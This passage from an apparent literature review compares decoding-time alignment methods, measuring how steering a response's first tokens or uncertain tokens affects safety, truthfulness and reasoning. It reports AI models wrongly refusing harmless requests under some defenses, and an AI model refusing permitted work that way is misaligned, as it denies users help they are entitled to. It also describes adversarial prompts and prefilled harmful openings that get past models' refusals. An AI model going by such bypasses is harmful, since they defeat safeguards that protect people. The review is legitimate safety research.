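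A 300-token response cut to 40% still has 120 tokens, far more than the handful that carry a refusal, so the result is much stronger evidence about long openings than about short ones. A separate reward model for instruction-following, the closest of the tested qualities to relevance, was 91% accurate with full responses, 87% with the first 30%, and 69% with the first 10%. The reward model for truthfulness was 85%, 83% and 64% accurate at the same lengths.

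The figures for truthfulness are surprising because the studies of drift found that errors come late, so the first 30% of two responses should reveal little about which one is more truthful. Both findings can be true if quality is fairly even within each response. A capable model writes a better beginning and a better end than a weak one, so comparing the beginnings identifies the better response, even though the beginning didn't cause the end to be good.

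The SHP test supports the same conclusion. Qi, Qiu and colleagues ran it on responses written by people because they suspected that the pattern might come from models writing one token at a time. The loss from shortening was smaller still, at three percentage points when only the first quarter of each response was kept. People can plan ahead and revise, so an early signal in their text is more likely to reflect consistent quality than commitment to an opening. Training reward models on the last 40% of each response would help to settle this. If they did equally well, the beginning would hold no special information.

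### Dropping weak candidates early

A program can use an early signal whatever its cause. A common way to get good responses without retraining is to generate many, score them with a reward model, and keep the best. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) saved computation by dropping weak candidates before they were complete. Their program starts far more responses than the computer's memory could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, the program scores the unfinished responses, stops the lowest-scoring share (half, in their main tests of quality), and continues the rest. It repeats this until the remaining responses are finished.

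Researchers scored 1,000 Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses to one prompt, first after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were clearly correlated. Stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual best response did would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still found that best response. That cutoff is known only afterwards, so the figure is a best case. Some of the correlation is also automatic, because the final score covers the same first 256 tokens.

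The program nevertheless performed well in practice. With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, it reached scores on a single processor that the ordinary method would have needed 16 to 32 processors to match. Averaged over three models, a judge model preferred the program's responses to the best of 120 complete responses 66.2% of the time. It preferred the best of 3,840 complete responses to that same baseline 62.9% of the time.

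Sun and colleagues warn that partial scores predict final ones better for some prompts than for others. They introduce the idea with two responses to a dangerous request, one of which begins with a refusal, and this is about the easiest case to judge early. Mathematical solutions are harder to judge early. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that scores after a third of a solution ranked candidates reliably, but that some solutions that looked weak after 32 to 64 tokens would eventually have been correct.

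The method also requires only that the eventual best response is seldom among the worst when scored, and it keeps checking as the responses grow. A controller that writes one opening and then leaves the model alone relies on the stronger assumption that the opening determines the rest.

### One decision or many

Length is the most visible difference between the answers that an opening decides and those that it doesn't, but what matters more is whether the later claims depend on the first. Suppose an answer begins with one claim, which is false 10% of the time, and continues with 60 more. If each of the 60 is also false 10% of the time regardless of the first, the opening explains none of the variation in how accurate the rest is. Suppose instead that a false first claim makes each later claim false half the time. The expected share of true claims in the rest is then 0.9 after a true start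 and 0.5 after a false one, which gives

variance explained by the first claim = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.0144

variance left over = 0.9 × (0.09/60) + 0.1 × (0.25/60) ≈ 0.0018

The first claim now accounts for about 89% of the variation, although the answer is just as long as before.

In GPT-4o's biographies, errors such as a wrong date of birth seem independent of the earlier text. In answers to the yes-or-no questions that Zhang and colleagues asked, later errors seem to depend on the initial verdict, because everything after it serves to justify it. Dependence is extreme in short answers, where the later tokens only complete a name that the first has begun. TruthfulQA answers are usually a sentence or two long, so the improvements from guided openings there are weak evidence about longer texts.

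An answer's length doesn't always predict how much its accuracy depends on its opening. A long biography that starts by confusing two people with the same name would be wrong almost throughout, and correcting its first sentence could fix most of it. A list of the five longest rivers in Africa takes only a few words, but each name could be wrong separately, and getting the first one right does little to help with the fifth.

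## Methods that write or steer the opening

Several research groups have built systems that control only the opening of a response. In some, a second model writes the opening or changes the probabilities of its first tokens. In others, a program inserts a fixed word or phrase. The original model always writes the rest, so these systems can be used to test the fourth premise, that controlling the opening achieves most of what controlling the whole response would, with less computation.

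### A small model drafts, a large model takes over

Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the method that Song and colleagues propose, pairs a large base model with a small aligned one. The small model drafts a response to the user's request. The large model then scores the draft, which is fast because a model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing text at once. At each position i, the program takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the large model gave to the last six draft tokens:

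Cᵢ = (pᵢ₋₅ × pᵢ₋₄ × … × pᵢ)^(1/6)

The program keeps the draft up to the first position where this value reaches 0.8, discards the rest, and has the large model continue from there.

Suppose the large model gives six consecutive draft tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.75. Their product is about 0.289, and its sixth root, the geometric mean, is about 0.81. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the large model takes over after the sixth token. If the first probability had been 0.1, the mean would have been only 0.59, and the program would have kept more of the draft. Any token with a probability below about 0.26 (0.8⁶) blocks the switch for as long as it is among the last six, even if the other five have probability 1. The threshold is equivalent to a perplexity of 1.25 or less over the six tokens.

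The rule tests whether the draft is predictable, not whether it is good. Lyu and colleagues found that a base model's token probabilities rise over the course of harmful answers as well as refusals, so a bad draft could pass the test. Song and colleagues themselves warn that if the draft model starts with nonsense, it would mislead the large model.

The quality of the opening therefore depends on the small model. Song and colleagues made theirs, Pilot-3B, by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 31,398 prompts. The training responses came from several aligned models, one with 70 billion parameters. The method needs few resources partly because other developers had already done some of the alignment work.

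### Results with a 70-billion-parameter base model

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks. The middle column shows results for a method from Lin and colleagues, which puts a few well-written example answers in the prompt.

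| Test | Base model alone | Examples in the prompt | Weak-to-Strong Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 2.48% | 9.82% | 23.65% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 45.90% | 76.50% | 85.43% |
| TruthfulQA, true | 48.35% | 86.90% | 86.05% |
| GSM8K | 82.34% | – | 82.49% |
| HumanEval | 51.83% | – | 53.05% |
| Time per token, relative to base | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The gain on AlpacaEval is large. Sampling several complete responses from the base model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest reached only 5.65%. The small model therefore seems to supply openings that the base model rarely generates on its own.

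On TruthfulQA, the drafted openings and the examples in the prompt both improved truthfulness, and they produced true answers about equally often. The drafted openings did better overall because 99.39% of their answers were informative, compared with 88.62% for the examples.

One of Song and colleagues' sample answers shows that a factual error can still follow a good opening. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, Llama-3-70B with a drafted opening correctly answered California, while two of the competing methods answered Georgia. But later in its answer, Llama-3-70B listed "Bartlett", which is a pear, among California's leading peach varieties.

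The method avoids fine-tuning the large model, but it saves little or no time when the model runs. On 20 prompts, Song and colleagues found that its time per token ranged from 16% less than the base model's with Llama-3-70B to 3% more with Llama-3.1-70B.

### How much of the answer is the opening?

These results support premise 4 only if the small model's part is short, and it may often not be, since the limit is 512 tokens. When Song and colleagues made the switching rule stricter, by raising the threshold or widening the window, the small model wrote more of each response and the AlpacaEval score rose sharply. Raising the limit on draft length from 256 tokens also helped, though each further increase helped less.

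Song and colleagues also looked at where the switch fell in 100 of Llama-3-70B's AlpacaEval responses. In 57, the large model took over after the detailed answer had begun, for example partway through a structured list. In 33, it took over during an analysis of the question before the detailed answer, and the other ten fit neither description. They conclude that the large model picks up a helpful style from the draft. That is plausible, but in more than half of these cases the draft had also begun to supply the content.

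Song and colleagues argue that Pilot-3B is too small to do as well alone, but they leave its complete responses out of the table that compares the methods on AlpacaEval. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the large model adds. One result suggests that it adds something. With Gemma-2 base models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain on AlpacaEval grew with the size of the base model, which would be surprising if the gain came entirely from the draft.

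Mathematics provides a cleaner test because in one pairing, unusually, the model that writes the opening is the stronger one. Alone, Pilot-3B solves 77.26% of the GSM8K problems and the base model Gemma-2-2B solves 33.59%. When Pilot-3B wrote the openings and Gemma-2-2B finished the solutions, the pair solved 39.12%, which closed only about 13% of the gap. The openings were short, because the switch usually comes early on mathematics problems. Song and colleagues correctly take the unchanged scores of the large base models as a sign that the method avoids the alignment tax. But the small pairing shows that a good opening did little to improve the accuracy of the rest of the solution.

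Song and colleagues also never had the small model write an equally long stretch later in the response. A direct test of premise 4 would have the small model write the first 100 tokens of some responses and 100 tokens from the middle of others, with the large model writing the rest. Position would matter if the early stretch helped much more, but if the two helped about equally, the gain would come from how much of the text the better-aligned model wrote.

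### Spending a fixed amount of divergence

Qi, Qiu and colleagues came closer to comparing equal amounts of intervention. They used a Llama-3 model trained on preferences with DPO, and its reference model, the version from before that training. In Length Control Decoding, the program samples the first t tokens from the preference-trained model and all later tokens from the reference model. They compared this with a baseline that mixes the two models at every position:

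P_mix(v) ∝ P_ref(v) × [P_DPO(v) / P_ref(v)]^a

At a = 0 this is the reference model, and at a = 1 it is the preference-trained one. By varying t and a, the researchers could plot the average reward of the responses against their total KL divergence from the reference model. In Length Control Decoding, divergence accumulates only over the first t tokens, because the reference model writes the rest.

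On 1,000 instructions, using only the preference-trained model for the opening gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than mixing the two models throughout. This is good evidence that the opening is an efficient place to intervene when the aim is to limit divergence. It doesn't compare early with late control, though, because the baseline also changes the opening and no test used the preference-trained model only later in the response. A second strategy, which used the preference-trained model wherever the two models diverged strongly, also beat the baseline. The advantage may therefore come from choosing positions where the models differ, many of which are early.

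A reward model scored the responses, so the result also depends on how well its scores match what people want. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may raise test scores while moving a model further from human values. A method that improves only the opening could have the same problem.

### Mixing in a safety-tuned model for two tokens

An older method changes the probabilities of the first tokens instead of drafting them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial prompts, which are built to get past a model's safety training. Even when such a prompt made a compliant first token the most likely, tokens that begin a refusal were still among the model's top candidates. Their method, *SafeDecoding*, aims to raise those tokens to first place.

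The researchers asked a model 36 harmful questions, kept the responses that GPT-4 recognized as refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on at most 72 of them, which took less than a minute. When a user sends a request, the original and the safety-tuned copy both compute probabilities for the next token. The program goes down the two ranked lists until they have at least five tokens in common, and gives each common token v a score:

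score(v) = p(v) + α × [p′(v) − p(v)]

Here p is the original model's probability and p′ is the copy's. With α = 1, the score would equal the copy's probability. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which exaggerates the difference between the models.

Suppose that for a harmful request the original model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a compliant first token and 0.1 to "I", which starts a refusal, while the copy assigns them 0.1 and 0.8. The compliant token scores 0.8 + 3 × (−0.7) = −1.3, and "I" scores 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.2, so the program picks "I". If the request is harmless and both models assign the same probabilities, the scores equal those probabilities and the method has no effect.

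The program applies this rule only to the first two tokens. Xu and colleagues reason that using it throughout would make responses too cautious and require running two models at every step. They also rely on earlier evidence that a compliant beginning is enough to keep a model complying. In their tests on Vicuna-7B, controlling more than two tokens made little difference to safety.

The table compares this method with using the safety-tuned copy for the entire response, based on their results for Vicuna-7B. The first two rows give the range over four kinds of adversarial prompt.

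| | Original model | SafeDecoding, first two tokens | Safety-tuned copy throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses without a refusal phrase | 88–100% | 0–4% | 0–18% |
| Harmfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.62–4.92 | 1.08–1.22 | 1.04–1.34 |
| MT-Bench, from 1 to 10 | 6.70 | 6.63 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.07 | 2.61 |

The copy scored poorly on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, because it had also learned to refuse harmless requests. Using it for only two tokens kept the safety benefit and avoided most of the drop in score, while adding 7% to the time per token (3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat). This is what premise 4 predicts for refusals. But the copy was trained only on refusals, so its results are weak evidence of what controlling the whole response can do.

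Xu and colleagues' main safety measure is also flawed because it treats any response containing a refusal phrase as safe, so it would miss responses that refuse at first and then comply. They call such responses rare, but they count 31 in 250, or 12%. The harmfulness scores, which come from GPT-4, are better evidence.

The method also needs a model that has learned to refuse. Dolphin, a version of Llama-2-7B that its developer released without refusal training, responded to 90% of one set of plain harmful requests without a refusal phrase. SafeDecoding reduced this rate only to 66%. With one kind of adversarial prompt, the rate stayed at 100% and the average harmfulness score rose from 3.04 to 3.60.

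### When someone else has written the opening

A method that controls the first two tokens can do little if harmful text already precedes them. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested SafeDecoding on responses that began with 10, 20 or 40 supplied tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 33% to 35% of cases, with or without SafeDecoding.

Their own method uses a small safety-trained model throughout the response. It builds on speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which saves time when the large model accepts them. Every seven tokens, the program computes the share of proposals the large model accepted. A high share suggests a harmless request, so the large model mostly determines the output. A low share suggests that the small model is proposing a refusal, so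 the program considers more of the small model's most probable tokens and gives them more weight.

With this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 3.6% to 9.7% of cases. It also took 11% less time per token than it did without any defense, and the 13-billion-parameter version took 29% less. Controlling the whole response therefore doesn't have to take more computing time than controlling the opening. However, the method reduced the larger model's ability, lowering its GSM8K score from 32.3% to 26.5%.

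### Forcing a single token

A controller can change as little as one token. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 72 refusals from a model and recorded how often each token came first. For every new request, harmful or not, their program picks the first token at random according to those frequencies, and the model writes the rest. All 72 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B began with "I", so the method makes every response from that model begin with "I". Refusals from larger and newer models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also always began with "I".

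"I" can begin "I cannot" or "I'd be happy to help", so by itself it does little to constrain the response. After a harmful request, however, an aligned model has learned to continue it with a refusal. The method rules out the other first tokens that an adversarial prompt might have made more likely, and lets the request determine what follows "I".

Gu and colleagues tested eight kinds of adversarial prompt. The average share of responses without a refusal phrase fell from 78.5% to 8% for Vicuna-7B, from 50.8% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 11% to 1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2 took 2% longer per token. Because phrase matching can miss a response that turns harmful later, two people read 50 of the supposedly harmless responses from each of four models and found no harmful continuations.

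Some of the effect may come from disrupting the opening that the adversarial prompt was meant to produce. To test this, the researchers forced the neutral word "Hi" instead. With one kind of adversarial prompt, "Hi" cut Vicuna-7B's rate from 88% to 46%, and the usual refusal tokens cut it to 6%, so disruption alone accounted for about half of the reduction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, "Hi" left the rate at 18%, while the refusal tokens brought it to zero.

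Longer forced openings made Llama-2-7B-Chat slightly safer and much less useful. Compared with no defense, ratings of its answers to ordinary requests fell by 1.5% with one forced token, 11.1% with two, and 23.5% with four. Harmfulness was the same with two tokens as with one and about 3% lower with four. This fits the earlier finding that a clearer refusal commits a model more firmly to refusing. Forcing the same opening on every user commits the model just as firmly when the request is harmless.

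Forcing even one token can lower performance when the answer has to follow a strict format. On HumanEval, where the model should return only code, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71.95% to 63.41% and Gemma-2-9B from 58.54% to 51.83%, even after the researchers removed the introductory sentence that the forced token produced. Qwen's drop amounts to 14 of the 164 tasks, though the researchers call the loss extremely marginal. Accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems stayed the same in three of the four models and fell by 1.5 points in the fourth.

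### Inserting a refusal only after a warning

A program can check which requests look dangerous and force refusals only on those. For each request, *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, computes the gradient for making the response "Sure" more likely and the one for "Sorry", then compares both with the average gradients for ten harmful example prompts. The comparison uses only the parts of the model where the harmful prompts' gradients resemble each other and differ from those of ten harmless prompts.

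If both comparisons show a strong similarity, the program flags the request and starts the response with one or two tokens of a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't". The model then continues as usual. Other requests go through unchanged. The check delays the first token by about 13 to 18 milliseconds, depending on the model, and computing the gradients takes extra memory.

Chiniya and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of first-token safety. It ensures that a flagged request receives the start of a refusal, but it doesn't cover later tokens or requests the detector misses. On XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, the detector caught 91% of the harmful requests, compared with 95% for an earlier detector that uses only "Sure".

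On XSTest, the new detector's gain came from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged 15 of the 250 harmless requests, compared with 32 for the earlier detector. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the new detector raised more false alarms than the earlier one, about 129 compared with 79 among 4,717 harmless requests. The claim by Chiniya and colleagues that their method cuts false positives by 52% therefore holds only for XSTest.

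The figures probably don't describe the complete system either. A program that only adds refusals can't make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, yet Chiniya and colleagues report a far lower false-positive rate on XSTest for their method than for ordinary decoding. They probably counted only the detector's flags and left out the model's own refusals of requests that passed the check.

### Refusing harmless requests

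General tests of helpfulness can miss this problem because they contain few requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest is harder because its harmless requests use alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. The table shows how often models wrongly refused these requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat's starting rates differ between studies, probably because the studies set it up and scored it differently.

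| Method | Model | Scored by | No defense | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger token | Llama-2-7B-Chat | – | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| One trigger token | Vicuna-7B | – | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| One trigger token | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| One trigger token | Gemma-2-9B | – | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Judge model | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal phrases | 26.8% | 65.6% |
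| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Judge model | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal phrases | 26.8% | 30.4% |

Gu and colleagues describe their refusal rates as nearly comparable with those of the undefended models, which is fair for Llama-2 and Vicuna, but Gemma-2-9B refused 22 more of the 250 harmless requests than it did undefended. SafeDecoding caused a similar increase when a judge model was used to assess the responses. By the same measure, the method from Wang and colleagues, which controls the whole response, caused almost no additional refusals, so controlling only the opening doesn't necessarily lead to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

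An increase of a few points in wrongful refusals can matter a great deal because most users have no harmful intent. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and 20 are harmless but sound dangerous. SafeDecoding's increase of 8.4 points would then cause about 1.7 additional wrongful refusals, more than the number of harmful requests. A developer might still accept that if the harm were severe, but it would not be worthwhile for milder harms.

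The two scores for SafeDecoding differ by 37 points because many responses contain a refusal phrase but still answer the question. Steering the first tokens toward refusals makes such phrases more common, whether or not an answer follows. Phrase matching therefore exaggerates both the method's safety and how often it refuses harmless requests.

A study that identifies refusals only by matching the openings of responses to known refusals can also undercount them. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many positions of a response in parallel rather than writing strictly from left to right. For one model's responses to XSTest's harmful requests, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while a trained classifier gave 97.5%. Most of the refusals that phrase matching missed presumably began with unusual words.

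Chiniya and colleagues' figures for SafeDecoding have the same problem. They counted refusals by matching patterns, so some of the responses they counted as wrongful refusals may well have gone on to help. They report a false-positive rate of 45.1% on XSTest, which seems to be a share of all 450 requests, including the harmful ones. Their precision and recall imply about 203 wrongful refusals among the 250 harmless requests, or 81%. This is an average over three model families, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for Llama-2 alone.

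### A first token with an adjustable threshold

These methods all steer a finished model toward openings it already uses. A developer can also train the model to begin every response with a token that marks its decision to refuse or answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on responses that each started with one of two such new tokens. The trained model produces one of these tokens first, and the token strongly influences what follows.

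Developers can adjust how often the model refuses by setting a threshold T. The program inserts the refusal token whenever the model gives it a probability above T. If that probability is 0.3, for example, the model refuses at T = 0.2 and answers at T = 0.5. Changing T requires no retraining, whereas developers usually adjust refusal rates by changing the share of refusals in the training data and training again.

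Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Lowering the threshold increased both correct and incorrect refusals, so adjusting it only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce one without increasing the other, the model has to get better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Training it on harmless requests that resemble the ones to refuse helped with that.

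They also trained a version with five refusal tokens, each for a different reason to refuse, such as safety, missing information, or a request beyond what the model can do. A developer could then make the model less strict about one category without changing the others. A fixed "I cannot" doesn't allow this, because the model uses the same words for every kind of refusal.

In this system, "refusal" includes declining to accept a false assumption, so the first token can also affect whether an answer is true. One example is the question of when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the response begins with the refusal token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the novel, which appeared in 1897. With a high threshold, it begins with the answer token and dates Orwell's supposed novel to 1952, the year Ralph Ellison published *Invisible Man*.

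## Steering at uncertain tokens instead of early ones

Methods that write or steer a response's opening choose where to intervene by counting tokens from the start. Several other methods intervene where the model is uncertain, regardless of position. Their designers think that only a few tokens in a response are decisive, that these can appear anywhere, and that uncertainty identifies them better than position does.

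The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which also underlies the branching factor. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each of the four 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Most tokens are closer to the first case. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that in a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning, just over half had an entropy below 0.01 and only 20% had one above 0.672.

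However, entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about how the response will end. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same outcome. Young's measure implies that a token can determine much of the outcome only if the model was uncertain about it, but many uncertain tokens don't affect the outcome.

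### Finding forks by resampling

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens that do matter. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, always choosing the most probable token. At each position in that answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the response 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They then weighted these answers by the probabilities of the tokens they had tried, which gave a distribution of final answers at each position. This is much like Young's expected harm, but for answers instead of harm.

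They then used a statistical model to look for sharp changes in this distribution. In one response, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" when it might have written "Robin". The distribution then shifted almost entirely to Mia Sara. Other changes came at tokens that look harmless, such as an opening parenthesis.

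Bigelow and colleagues analyzed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of responses with at least one sharp change was zero for coin-flip puzzles, 7% for short stories, 27% for GSM8K, 43% for MMLU, and 63% for a puzzle about the last letters of four names. In most responses without a sharp change, the model favored one answer from start to finish, so the prompt had largely determined the outcome. The last-letter puzzle had the most early changes. On GSM8K and two other tasks, most changes came in the middle, and on MMLU many came near the end.

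With 30 samples, a share near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so some apparent changes could be noise. In the follow-up *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used two newer eight-billion-parameter models and took at least 200 samples for each alternative token, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Most of the small fluctuations disappeared, but a few sharp changes remained. Forks therefore seem to be real, but rarer than the noisy curves suggested.

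This method can't find a decisive token that the model chose with near certainty, because it tries only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. It also used about a million tokens per analyzed response in the original study, which is far too many for a controller, so a practical method needs a signal that takes less computation.

### Borrowing words from a small aligned model

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) use the probability of the base model's top token to decide where to steer. They first repeated the comparison by Lin and colleagues with larger models, and called a position alignment-related if the base model ranked the aligned model's token lower than third. The top token's probability was below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions. If about 6% of positions are alignment-related, as Lin and colleagues found in smaller models, roughly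 half of the positions below 0.5 are false alarms, which is still far better than choosing 11% of positions at random.

In Nudging, the large base model generates text until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. The program then inserts the next word from a small aligned model, and the base model continues from there. The response ends when the small model produces an end-of-text token at one of these points. Because the program inserts whole words, the two models can have different vocabularies and come from different developers.

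In one example, Llama-2-70B on its own immediately gives a wrong answer to an arithmetic question. With Nudging, the small model supplies "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, and the base model then works through the steps and answers correctly. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Models (large, small) | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large aligned model | Nudging |
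|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.2% | 40.8% |

Only around 10% of the tokens came from the small model, and an efficient version would take about 15% longer than the base model alone. The results are impressive, but the base models had low scores to begin with. Gemma-2-27B almost certainly knows at least as much as the two-billion-parameter model that beat it by 43 points, so it probably scored low because it failed to follow instructions, and much of the gain comes from fixing that. Fei and colleagues also picked the thresholds that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the others.

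Unlike Weak-to-Strong Decoding, Nudging lets the small model add words again at any point after the opening. But the main comparisons include no version that stops nudging after the opening, so they don't show how much the small model's later words contributed.

### Reweighting only the uncertain tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, adjust the base model's probabilities without inserting another model's words. They train a value model to estimate, from an unfinished response, how highly a reward model would score the finished one. Wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program takes the ten most probable tokens and reweights them:

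P′(v) ∝ P(v) × e^(β × V(v))

V(v) is the estimated value of the response with token v added, and β, normally 1, sets the strength of the steering. The base model's probabilities are unchanged at all other positions.

This formula has the most effect where the model is uncertain. Suppose a good token has value 1 and a bad one has value 0. If each has a probability of 0.5, steering raises the good token's probability to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. If the good token starts at 0.03, it rises only to 0.08, a gain of 0.05. For small β, the expected gain at a position is about β times the variance of V across the candidate tokens. If the value model is accurate, that variance is Young's information at that position, measured for reward instead of harm.

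Entropy gating may therefore work partly because it is used with reweighting. Reweighting has little effect on a bad token that the model is confident in unless the difference in value is large, whereas a program can overwrite the token however confident the model is.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests, general instructions, and TruthfulQA. In nearly all models, performance peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of the tokens. Steering about 20% usually worked as well as generating eight complete responses and choosing the best, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 10, of responses to 100 prompts from each of two tests.

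| Test | Model | Base | Aligned version | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-4B | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Harmful requests | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| General instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| General instructions | Qwen3-4B | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
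| General instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Steering only the uncertain tokens did about as well as steering all of them. It did slightly better on general instructions and slightly worse on harmful requests in two of the three models. The steered Llama-3.2-3B base model scored 5.33 on safety here, against 9.04 for the aligned version, which contradicts Hu and colleagues' claim that steered Llama-3 base models match the aligned versions on safety.

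### Early and uncertain tokens at the same budget

Hu and colleagues also compared gates, the rules that decide which tokens to steer. With Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, they varied the share of steered tokens and selected those tokens by entropy, by position (the first w tokens), by attention patterns, or at random. Entropy gave the best results across nearly the whole range of shares, and random selection did poorly.

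On harmful requests, steering the first tokens was competitive with steering tokens selected by entropy when the share of tokens steered was small, but the benefit soon leveled off. On general instructions, steering the first tokens made responses worse as the share grew. Much of this difference is explained by where the tokens selected by entropy fell. They were concentrated early in responses to harmful requests, so the two methods steered many of the same tokens, but they were spread much more evenly in responses to general instructions.

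This is the most direct evidence so far that early position is a proxy for something else. But responses were capped at 256 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about long answers. The position gate also steered every token in its window, including those the base model was already sure of, and steering such tokens can do damage. The gate may have performed worse because it steered these tokens, not because it steered too early.

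Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in mathematics in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. A small base model solved 25.7% of the problems when a stronger model wrote the first 25% of the tokens, about the same as when the stronger model wrote a random 25% (26.4%). It solved 29.1% when the stronger model replaced only about 4% of the tokens, at positions where the two models disagreed strongly. The strongest disagreements tended to come early and where the base model was uncertain, but replacing all the early tokens was a poor way to correct them.

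However, entropy isn't always the best basis for choosing which tokens to steer. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by adding a fixed vector to their internal states, either to reduce toxicity or to make the text more fearful or sad. They let every gate steer the same share of tokens. One of their own gates picks the tokens whose internal state points least toward the desired behavior. Another also accounts for how far the recent text has drifted from that behavior.

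With small budgets, these two gates changed the behavior two to three times as much as gates based on entropy or random choice, and the entropy gates did worst. With the drift-based gate, steering about half of the tokens produced 89% to 92% of the emotional shift from steering all of them. In a separate test of toxicity steering on general instructions, steering about half of the tokens raised perplexity from 23.0 to 23.9, while steering every token raised it to 41.2.

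Entropy may have done so much worse here because the intervention was an added vector. Such a vector doesn't depend on the model having several plausible tokens to choose from, so uncertain positions have no special advantage. Entropy is also unrelated to the particular behavior the vector promotes. Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test a gate limited to early tokens, so their results are evidence against entropy as a universal marker but don't support using position instead.

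### Checking by segment or at fixed intervals

Uncertainty can also determine when to check a response instead of which token to change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, end a segment just before each token whose entropy exceeds a threshold. They reason that models are usually confident within a unit of meaning and uncertain at the start of the next. A reward model then scores the response so far, and the program accepts the new segment with probability

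min(1, e^((r − τ)/β))

where r is the score, τ is the required score, and β here sets the tolerance for low scores. If the score is one point too low and β is 1, the program keeps the segment 37% of the time. Otherwise, it discards the segment and samples another.

Li and colleagues' method checks segments throughout the response against a required score that rises as the response grows. They start that score a little higher than they otherwise would because they consider early segments more critical. The method cut decoding time by about 70% compared with earlier reward-guided methods. Scores of unfinished text were also more accurate when segments ended at uncertain tokens than when they ended at fixed lengths.

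In *STARS* (ICML 2026), Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) check every 15 or 30 tokens instead. They object that a model can state a falsehood with great confidence, so its entropy stays low and an entropy-based check never runs. The wrong verdicts that Zhang and colleagues studied may be an example, since raising the temperature hardly changed the error rates. Fixed intervals also let a computer process many responses in step, without shorter segments having to wait for the longest.

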